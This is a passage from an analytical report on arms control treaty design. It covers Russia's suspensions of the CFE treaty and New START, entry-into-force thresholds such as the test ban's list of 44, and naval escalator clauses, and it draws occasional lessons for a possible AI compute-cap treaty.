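- membership of the treaty for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia,
- entry into force of the adapted version.

A state that suspends a treaty because of a breach can resume it when the other side corrects the breach. These proposals, however, were for a different treaty, so Russia's return depended on a renegotiation that many governments had to agree to. Lachowski (2008), in *Conventional arms control*, also reported worrying reactions to the weakening of the treaty in the South Caucasus, where Armenia and Azerbaijan were still in conflict.

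The other parties kept observing the treaty. In 2011 the United States and its NATO allies stopped sending Russia their data but continued to exchange it among themselves and with other parties. Russia stopped attending the consultative group in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). The suspension lasted almost sixteen years, and the treaty set no deadline for Russia to either resume or leave.

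Russia's withdrawal led the NATO members that were parties to the treaty to suspend it too. NATO announced that they intended to do so "for as long as necessary". The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw* (2023) explained that the treaty could no longer be meaningfully implemented in practice. The United States suspended all its obligations towards every other party, including its allies, from 7 December 2023.

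The United States based its suspension on a fundamental change of circumstances. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as depositary, recorded this ground in its *Notification in accordance with Article XXII, paragraph 3* (2023). The White House argued in the *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023) that Russia's withdrawal, combined with its war against Ukraine, another party, had altered circumstances essential to the parties' consent. Russia's withdrawal was lawful, so it could not serve as a material breach.

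The argument has weaknesses. A change of circumstances must be unforeseen, but the treaty's exit clause shows that its drafters foresaw that a party might leave. The United States had also kept applying the treaty for years after Russia stopped. The full-scale war between two parties was a much better example of fundamental change than a withdrawal, but it was already twenty months old. Russia, the state most likely to contest the American claim, had just ceased to be a party.

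### How Russia suspended New START

New START limited Russia and the United States each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could conduct up to eighteen inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them.

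Russia refused by using a narrow provision in the treaty that let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. It exempted all of its facilities at once, saying that travel and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that the exemption was for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission four days before it was due to begin.

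The State Department found Russia in breach of New START in January 2023. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. The suspension took effect on 28 February, the day Russia formally notified the United States. The table shows what each side did. It draws mainly on the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) and on Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a law student's detailed study of the suspension.

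| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Said it would keep them | Continued to observe them |
| Data on forces, twice a year | Stopped in February 2023 | Withheld from March 2023, though it published totals in May |
| Notices of changes in the status and location of weapons | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Notices of missile launches | Continued, under a separate agreement of 1988 | Continued |
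| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Refused from June 2023 |
| Flight data from missile tests | Stopped | Stopped |
| Meetings of the consultative commission | Refused | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |

### The legal dispute over New START

Russia's foreign ministry claimed both a material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. The alleged breach concerned 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that the United States no longer counted but, according to Russia, had not properly converted to roles outside the treaty. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers on 1 March 2023, so if Russia was right about all 97, the true total was 897. An excess of 97 could well be a material breach, but the treaty's consultative commission was the place to examine it, and Russia was refusing to meet.

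The claim of changed circumstances was broader. Russia said that the United States was openly seeking its "strategic defeat", contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble. Even if the relationship had changed fundamentally, the duty to stay below 1,550 warheads was no heavier than before. Russia had an argument about inspections, since it might not want American officers at its nuclear bases while American weapons were helping Ukraine. But Russia had started the war, and a state cannot invoke a change that results from its own breach of a duty owed to another party to the treaty. Whether the invasion breached a duty owed to the United States is open to argument.

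The State Department called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia remained bound by the treaty. Fella and colleagues note that the United States regards both of Russia's suspensions as violations because neither treaty provides for suspension. But the absence of a clause cannot decide whether a suspension is legal, since the United States relied on general law to suspend the CFE treaty nine months later. The stronger US argument was that the United States had committed no breach and had offered to receive Russian inspectors.

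Because the United States considered the suspension invalid, it could also treat each report or notice Russia withheld as a new violation and respond with countermeasures, without suspending the treaty itself. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) said that Washington remained committed to full and mutual implementation. The countermeasures were easy to reverse, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. They probably gave Washington little leverage, because Russia had already decided to do without American data and inspections.

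Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible* reports that Russia said its decision "could be reversible" if Washington made good-faith efforts at general de-escalation. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports. The United States could not have met these conditions by improving its own compliance with the treaty. Heather Williams, an arms control specialist whom Johnson quotes, thinks Russia was probably trying to use New START as leverage over Ukraine. The suspension was still in effect when the treaty expired in February 2026.

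### What the United States could no longer see

Before the suspension, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications. Satellites can find missile silos and submarines, but they can't reliably show how many warheads a missile carries. Under the treaty, when inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked the number. They could do this up to ten times a year.

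Even such a small sample made cheating risky. Suppose that Russia had put undeclared warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and that inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the inspectors would have a 65 percent chance of catching at least one. Without inspections and declarations to check them against, the chance of catching Russia this way fell to zero.

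Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department concluded that Russia had probably stayed close to the limit during 2024 and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but acknowledged that some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections and data. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, notes that in three successive reports the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit.

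The State Department did not find that this noncompliance threatened American national security. A few extra warheads among about 1,500 would hardly change the balance. The uncertainty would be more serious in a treaty where a small excess could give one side a decisive advantage, or where the monitored activity could grow quickly once inspections stopped.

### Ukraine and the landmine convention

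Unable to withdraw from the landmine convention in wartime, Ukraine suspended it in July 2025. It had a stronger practical reason than Russia had for either of its suspensions, but a weak legal one. Russia never joined the convention, so its use of mines did not breach it, and Ukraine could not rely on material breach. Ukraine also could not present its own use of mines as a countermeasure, because it owed its duties under the convention to states that had not wronged it. The Vienna Convention's rules on suspension for breach also do not apply to provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. The most plausible ground left is a change of circumstances, but each party to the landmine convention promises "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the withdrawal clause shows that the drafters considered war.

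Helfer notes that states may sometimes be able to suspend a treaty when war breaks out, though lawyers disagree about when. This is unlikely to apply to a treaty written largely to govern conduct in war. Other parties objected to Ukraine's declaration, and they have the stronger legal case. If a party could suspend the convention whenever it was at war, the bar on leaving during a war would have no effect. Their objections also matter because silence could look like acceptance and help the next state that wanted to do the same.

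Defenders of Ukraine's decision can reply that the convention gave a state under invasion no lawful way to use a weapon that its attacker was using freely. A clause modelled on Article 4 of the covenant could have provided one. It might have allowed mines only along a defended front, required the state to map and report them, and kept in force the bans on transfer and the duty to clear mined land. Supporters of the convention would probably have refused such a clause, because armies most want mines during war, and an exception for national survival would allow many of the uses the ban was meant to prevent.

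### Whether to write a suspension clause

The most common objection to a suspension clause is that states will use it. The GATT record supports this, and Russia stretched the inspection exemption in New START from single facilities to its whole nuclear force. A clause gives a government a ready justification for suspending and lets it avoid the charge of breach. It may also weaken the other parties' response, because they cannot easily take countermeasures against a lawful suspension.

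Russia suspended two treaties that had no suspension clause, despite doubts about whether this was legal. In both cases it decided for itself which duties to drop, for how long and on what terms it might return. Caroline Zisette's *Treaties in Limbo*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, argues for clearer rules on how long a suspension may last and which obligations it may cover, with some basic verification continuing during a dispute. Such a clause would resemble the covenant's list of rights that no emergency can override. Russia might have ignored it, but the United States could then have pointed to a specific breach instead of arguing over general law.

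The time limit is harder to get right. If New START had allowed a suspension of no more than a year, Russia would have had to resume inspections or leave in early 2024. It might well have left, and the United States would have lost Russia's public commitment to the treaty's numerical limits two years before the treaty expired. But without a time limit, a suspension can last for many years. The remaining parties to the CFE treaty kept observing it for almost sixteen years after one of its most important members had stopped. A short limit that the parties could extend only by agreement would at least make them decide periodically whether the arrangement was still worth keeping.

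Suspending a compute cap can also have effects that outlast the suspension. Trade can largely return to its former pattern after an emergency tariff ends, but a state that completes a large training run while the cap is suspended still has the trained system afterwards. Its return to the treaty would not restore the earlier balance unless the suspension clause also required the state to delete the system or place it under joint control, and a state that had just suspended the treaty out of fear would be reluctant to do either.

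The GATT remedy of equivalent retaliation would not work well for a compute cap. When a country suspends a tariff concession, its trading partners can raise their own tariffs in return, which costs the first country sales and gives it a reason to restore the concession. If a country suspended a compute cap and its rivals responded by training equally large systems, they would be starting the race that the cap was meant to prevent. A safer clause would let a government suspend a few minor duties in an emergency, but never the cap or the inspections that verify it. A party that could no longer accept the cap would have to withdraw and serve its notice period, during which inspections would continue.

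## Entry into force by number, by name or by weight

The rules on leaving and suspending a treaty apply only once the treaty has met its threshold for entry into force. A high threshold assures each state that it will not have to restrain itself while its rivals are not bound. It also lets any state whose ratification is needed block the treaty for everyone.

### Three kinds of threshold

A treaty can make its entry into force depend on a certain number of ratifications, ratification by particular states, or ratification by states that together account for a given share of the problem it addresses. Many treaties combine these conditions.

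| Treaty | What entry into force requires | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 ratifications | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus 40 others | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
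| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications, by states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 16 March 1998 | 16 February 2005 |
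| Paris Agreement | 55 ratifications, by states with 55 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 |

A rule that brings a treaty into force after a set number of ratifications gives no state a veto, and it can put pressure on undecided states. *Article XXI Entry Into Force*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces that convention's rule, which set entry into force at 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which fixed the date. Another 22 states ratified during the 180 days, including the United States, whose Senate gave its approval five days before the deadline. Once Hungary had ratified, opponents in the Senate could keep the United States out of the convention but could not stop it from taking effect, and a country outside it would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate.

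A treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications can enter into force without the states that matter most. Honduras deposited the 50th ratification of the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty on 24 October 2020 (Kimball, *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*, 2020), and the treaty took effect 90 days later with no nuclear-armed state as a party. Whether this is a failure depends on the treaty's purpose. Drawing on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, Bennett found in *Evolution of Treaties* (2025) that a treaty meant to create a taboo needs as many states as possible, while treaties on weapons of mass destruction depend on the sponsorship of large states.

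Naming states solves this problem if the named states want the treaty. The NPT named only its three depositaries, which had led the negotiations. France and China, the other nuclear powers of the time, could not delay its entry into force by staying out, and neither joined until 1992.

### A game with ten states

Suppose ten states are considering a treaty under which each would restrain itself. A state that restrains itself loses 4 and gives each of the ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1. Without a treaty, a state would lose 4 to gain 1 by restraining itself, so none does, and each gets 0. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 4 = 6.

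If the treaty needs all ten ratifications, every state is decisive. It gets 6 by ratifying and 0 by refusing, so it ratifies.

With a threshold of five, each of the five members gets 5 − 4 = 1, while each outsider gets the full 5. If a member refused to take part, the treaty would fail and that member would lose its 1, so it stays. An outsider that joined would get 6 − 4 = 2 instead of 5, so it stays out. Membership settles at five, but each state would rather be an outsider, so all of them may wait for others to join first.

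| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Refusals that block the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | No outsiders | 60 | 1 |

Raising the threshold increases the total gain but makes the treaty easier to block. A government may refuse to join for reasons outside the game, such as losing a vote in its legislature. If each state independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, a treaty that needed all ten states would enter into force only about 35 percent of the time and would be worth 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 to the average state. A treaty that needed five would almost certainly enter into force and would be worth 3. The lower threshold is better if each state's chance of refusing exceeds about 7 percent.

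A state can also sell its ratification. If the treaty needs ten ratifications to enter into force, the other nine states would together gain 54, so they could pay the last state a large amount and still be better off.

### Whether the threshold is believable

The economist Scott Barrett raised a deeper difficulty in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). The threshold of ten works only if the other nine would give up when one refuses. But the nine would each get 5 instead of 0 by going ahead, so they have reason to sign a new treaty among themselves. A state that expects this will refuse and get 9 instead of 6.

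The next state can reason the same way, and membership shrinks until five remain. If one of those five left, the other four would each pay 4 to receive 4. They would lose nothing by abandoning the treaty, so their threat to do so is believable. Without outside enforcement, the ten states get the five-member treaty whatever number they write into the text.

Barrett's general conclusion was that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many states only when full cooperation would be little better than no cooperation. Suppose that in the game each state lost 9 instead of 4 by showing restraint. If one of the ten members left, the other nine would gain nothing and might well give up. That prospect could hold all ten together, but each would have a net gain of only 1.

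A later paper, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009) by Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, explains why governments still write thresholds into treaties. In its model, states choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. They choose one that leads only some of them to join, and even states that plan to stay out may agree to it, because an outsider in the ten-state game benefits from a rule that keeps five others in the treaty.

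Negotiators can also change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, which Barrett considers central to its success. In the game, a state always gains 3 by staying outside a treaty already in force, so a trade penalty of more than 3 would lead every state to join. The threshold then only needs to be high enough that the members' trade restrictions impose such a penalty.

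Military and technological rivals also lose when others stay out of a treaty, because outsiders pull ahead while members hold back. Suppose each outsider lowers every member's payoff by 1. Five members would then get 1 − 5 = −4 each, and no treaty with fewer than eight members would leave them better off. This helps explain why arms control negotiators insist that particular states join, even though any of those states could then block the treaty.

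### The test ban's list of 44

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban chose the 44 states by formula. Annex 2 of the treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), lists members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors. This neutral-looking formula covered the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT. It also gave Bangladesh, Peru and Vietnam a veto over entry into force, though nobody expected them to test a bomb soon.

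India objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) making Indian ratification a condition of entry into force without India's consent. It blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). But the vote did not change the ratification requirement, and India has never signed.

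By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga in July. Only 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine.

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
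- Russia signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023.

Even if each of the 44 listed states had decided independently and been 95 percent likely to ratify, the chance of all of them ratifying would have been only about one in ten. In practice their decisions are linked, which makes the deadlock harder to break. Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India, and the American refusal to ratify gives China a reason to wait.

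The treaty provides for conferences of the ratifying states to speed up ratification. These states can adopt diplomatic measures by consensus, but they cannot lower the threshold. At the September 2025 conference, they regretted that the listed holdouts had made no progress for many years.

### Russia takes back its ratification

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, voted unanimously on 18 October 2023 to revoke the ratification of 2000. Its chairman complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. Russia said its aim was parity, and it remains a signatory. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* (*Moscow's Warning on Nuclear Tests*) reports that Russia also said it would not test nuclear weapons as long as the United States did not.

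Revoking its ratification was easier for Russia than withdrawing from a treaty in force would have been. The test ban has the usual withdrawal clause, which requires a party to cite extraordinary events and give six months' notice, but a treaty has no parties until it enters into force, so Russia had to do neither. Ratifying a blocked treaty is therefore a weaker commitment than ratifying one in force, and the ratification becomes less attractive to keep the longer other states hold out.

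The revocation has changed little in practice so far. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned facilities in the treaty's monitoring network. It finished the last of them in December 2023, a month after the revocation took effect, and still sends their data to Vienna. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, described this cooperation in an interview with the newspaper Kommersant (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, or *It Worries Me When States Allow for a Return to Nuclear Testing*).

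### What the test ban achieves without being in force

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than 12 in the three decades since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since it opened for signature.

The treaty is only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations had begun, and a state that intends to test has good reason not to sign. But the treaty turned several separate moratoria into a common standard and established a network to monitor compliance, which is now more than 90 percent complete. It monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The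 network was designed to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth. It can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

The treaty also prohibits smaller explosions, and for these its legal status begins to matter. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test at the Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, which Floyd said were far too weak for it to identify. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR estimated that the signal matched an unmuffled underground explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes. If the explosion was muffled, its yield could have been several hundred tonnes or more. A small earthquake was also possible, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the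 charge.

If the treaty were in force, its members could ask China for clarification and then request an inspection at the site. The preparatory organisation has rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, but it cannot carry out a real one. The lack of inspections may matter less in this case than supporters of the treaty suggest, because the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, when much of the evidence would have faded. It still matters politically, because President Donald Trump had already announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and there is no agreed way to show whether those countries are testing.

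The Arms Control Association reports that his administration took no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, though the association's director believes the White House is still exploring the option. In August, an EU statement urged states to ratify the treaty while funding problems were straining the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

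### How Kyoto made Russia decisive

A weighted threshold makes a treaty's entry into force depend on large states without naming them. Whether any one of them can block it depends on how the weights add up, which can change after negotiations end.

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only if industrialised states with at least 55 percent of that group's emissions ratified it, so refusals by states with more than 45 percent would block it. The United States, with 36.1 percent, could not block it alone. But after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, further refusals totalling more than 8.9 percent would be enough. Russia had 17.4 percent, so it gained a veto that it had not held when it signed. Japan, with 8.5 percent, would also have gained a veto when Australia refused in 2002, but it had already ratified.

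Russia used its position to bargain. In the 2001 negotiations, it got its yearly allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests raised from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect 90 days later, more than seven years after its adoption.

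Russia received these concessions even though its target required no cuts, since its emissions had already fallen so far with the collapse of Soviet industry. The protocol's threshold counted emissions from 1990, before that collapse, so Russia's weight in it was out of date. A fixed base year stops states from arguing over the figures during ratification, but it can give a declining state a veto and a rising one no weight. Negotiators who used computing capacity as the measure for an AI treaty would have this problem within a few years.

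### Why Paris was quick

The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption. It also required 55 states and 55 percent of emissions, but it measured that share against the emissions of the whole world. By the official figures, China accounted for about 20 percent and the United States for about 18, so the two together could not have blocked it. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and the European Union's ratification a month later brought the total past 55 percent.

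The Paris Agreement's threshold counts emissions from more countries than Kyoto's did, which gives each large emitter less power to block entry into force. This advantage probably explains only a small part of the speed. Each state sets its own target under the agreement, so ratifying it demanded little, and President Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote. Governments also wanted the agreement in force before the American election of November 2016, because its waiting period for withdrawal would then begin. An agreement that imposed a binding limit could take years to enter into force with the same threshold.

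### Waiving the conditions

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, set unusually demanding conditions for its entry into force. Every state in the region and every outside power with territory there had to ratify it, and the nuclear powers had to accept a protocol promising to respect the zone. Each member also needed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

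The negotiators allowed any state to waive these conditions when it ratified, and the treaty then applied between that state and the others that had done the same. By April 1969 eleven states had waived them, which was enough to set up the treaty's own agency. Brazil ratified but did not waive the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it. Argentina signed but did not ratify. These two countries had the most advanced nuclear programmes in the region, and they became bound by the treaty only in 1994, after they had settled their rivalry directly. Cuba was the last state in the region to join, in 2002.

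The waiver let willing states put the treaty into force for themselves, while cautious states could wait until the full threshold was met. This suited a zone in which most members had no rival they feared. If the states whose restraint matters are unwilling to waive, the treaty binds only the others. The test ban has no waiver, and adding one would help only modestly. Its 179 ratifying states could inspect one another, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

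### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, while they wait for ratifications. Provisional application is binding, but a state can normally end it by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, gives examples from trade, energy and arms control. The GATT of 1947 operated under a protocol of provisional application for its entire existence, almost half a century. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe began provisionally in July 1992, nearly four months before it entered into force. The landmine convention let states apply its core prohibition provisionally from the day they ratified.

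Provisional application is quick, but it can bind a state to a treaty its legislature never approved. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but did not ratify it. In 2009 an arbitral tribunal held that the treaty had applied to Russia provisionally, which allowed shareholders of the oil company Yukos to pursue claims that ended in awards of about $50 billion. A cautious government will therefore want the treaty to specify which articles apply early. For a compute cap, these might be the articles on declarations and inspections, so that each side could see the other's data centres before accepting the limit.

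The test ban's monitoring network operates under a looser arrangement. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 and send it data on what they call a testing and provisional basis, but they do not provisionally apply the treaty's prohibition. States have also looked for voluntary substitutes for inspections. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then headed the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction.

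### What signatories owe in the meantime

Floyd argues that 188 states have already committed themselves not to test. The interim duty of signatories under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention broadly supports his argument, since a nuclear explosion would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of a test ban. But that duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not join.

The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the first Trump administration said that it would not seek ratification. Whether that ended the American duty is debatable. Rydberg thinks that a state can release itself through conduct alone only in very narrow circumstances, when it acts openly and unambiguously. To free itself from the statute of the International Criminal Court, the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2002 that it did not intend to join. It is still listed as a signatory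 of the test ban.

Delay creates a second doubt, because under Article 18 the duty continues for a state that has ratified only if entry into force is "not unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government that wanted to escape the duty could plausibly argue that the delay is undue.

### Keeping members after entry

An entry threshold makes a state's choice decisive only when the treaty is entering into force, so it gives the state no incentive to stay afterwards. If all ten states in the game ratify and one later leaves, Article 55 of the Vienna Convention keeps the treaty in force among the other nine, and the departing state gets 9 instead of 6.

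Negotiators can set a second threshold for keeping a treaty in force, like the six-party minimum in the Convention on the Political Rights of Women. If the ten-state treaty ended whenever membership fell below ten, a state that left would again get 0. But every member would then hold a permanent veto, and Barrett's objection would also apply, since the other nine could make a new treaty. The threat to end the treaty is more believable for a compute cap between a few rivals, because a state would have little reason to keep restraining itself after its main competitor had left. A clause that ends the treaty unless the remaining parties vote to continue would let them keep it without negotiating a new one.

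### Whether design explains who ratifies

*Signed but Not Sealed*, a recent analysis from Uppsala University, suggests that treaty design may matter less than this discussion implies. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements to see why some states sign but fail to ratify. They tested the number of verification mechanisms, whether the agreement had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it had two parties or more. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signatures and ratifications, though more verification was weakly associated with a slightly smaller gap. They conclude that domestic politics probably decides whether states ratify, and point to the two-thirds majority required in the US Senate.

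The result is preliminary and came from a two-day research sprint, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* describes as an online event with more than 20 teams. A count of verification mechanisms is a poor measure of how intrusive each one is. The data give the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a gap of 100 percent, although its negotiators never meant anyone to ratify it. Some figures also differ from the UN's records, which list 25 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty that have yet to ratify it, while the database lists 33. A finding of no significant relationship in 128 very different agreements does not rule out a moderate one. The argument from domestic politics comes from individual cases and earlier literature, and the team did not test it on these data.

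The analysis did not test entry thresholds, so it leaves the question open for them. Its measure, the share of signatories that have not ratified, would also not capture their effect. The test ban treaty is not in force, although only nine of its 188 signatories, under 5 percent, have yet to ratify. The Arms Trade Treaty has a gap several times as large, but it needed only 50 ratifications from any states and has been in force since December 2014.

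## Automatic responses to another state's conduct

Once a treaty is in force, a state outside it may build what the members have given up, or a member may violate it. The other members could withdraw, but they would also lose the limits on one another. Some agreements specify in advance which term will change if another state's conduct passes a defined threshold, while the other terms stay in force. An escalator clause raises a limit, and a snapback clause restores lifted sanctions unless the states concerned decide to keep them lifted.

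Neither device is fully automatic, because a government still has to invoke it. But once one government does, the others cannot stop the consequence just by withholding consent.

### The Washington limits and Japan's notice

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop competing to build battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), signed in Washington, limited each capital ship, the largest class of warship, to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

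The treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice. Under the closing articles, reproduced by the digital library ibiblio, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. This meant that no member had to keep to the limits after another left, but also that one government could end them for the other four. All five had to hold a conference within a year of the notice.

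Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. Its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the fixed ratio between the fleets. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would bind everyone for two more years, which left time to negotiate. The powers used that time to write a new treaty, but Japan did not sign it.

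### The escalator clause of 1930

The five powers had signed a second treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, in London in 1930. Its third part limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan only. France and Italy remained free to build these ships, so Britain might need more of them than its limits allowed. Article 21 dealt with this problem in five steps.

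1. One of the three decides that new construction by an outside power has materially affected its security.
2. It tells the other two how much extra tonnage it needs, in which categories of ship, and why.
3. It may then add that tonnage, without waiting and without their consent.
4. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same categories.
5. All three consult about the situation.

Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The United States, which had the same limit, replied that it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons as well, according to *Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share was 40,000 × 105,500 / 150,000, or about 28,000 tons. It did not have enough old destroyers to fill that share, so it proposed to keep 11,059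 tons of them and about 15,600 tons of submarines. The three navies together now planned to keep almost 107,000 tons, including Britain's original 40,000.

Japan's submarines raised a legal problem because Britain had invoked Article 21 only for destroyers. American officials told the Japanese embassy that Japan was entitled to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, provided it invoked Article 21 itself. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Japan was prepared to do so. The United States was defending the procedure rather than the limit. Japan would have broken the treaty if it had kept the submarines without invoking the article.

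In December Britain announced that it would use the clause again, to keep five old cruisers. Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4* (1936) records that Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, told the House of Commons that the international situation had deteriorated. Article 21 applied only if an outside power had undertaken new construction, and Hoare did not mention any. The United States had already said that it would not object, and Japan responded by keeping one old cruiser of 3,120 tons. The treaty's limits were to expire two weeks later, so the other parties had little reason to insist on the wording. Even so, Britain was treating the clause as a general permission within six months of first using it.

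### The clauses of 1936

The next treaty, which the United States, France and Britain signed in London in March 1936, did not limit the total size of their fleets. Norman Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that he regretted this and the absence of Japan and Italy. The treaty limited the size and guns of each ship. It also required each party to announce its building plans every year and then wait four months before starting a ship.

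The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* was to run until the end of 1942 and had no withdrawal clause, but four of its provisions loosened particular terms in response to other states' conduct.

| Article | Trigger | What the parties could then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power fails to accept a 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Fit 16-inch guns | None |
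| 6 | Any power's cruiser building affects a party's security, in that party's opinion | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | The usual four months for each ship |
| 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits on ships and guns for the rest of the treaty | Three months |
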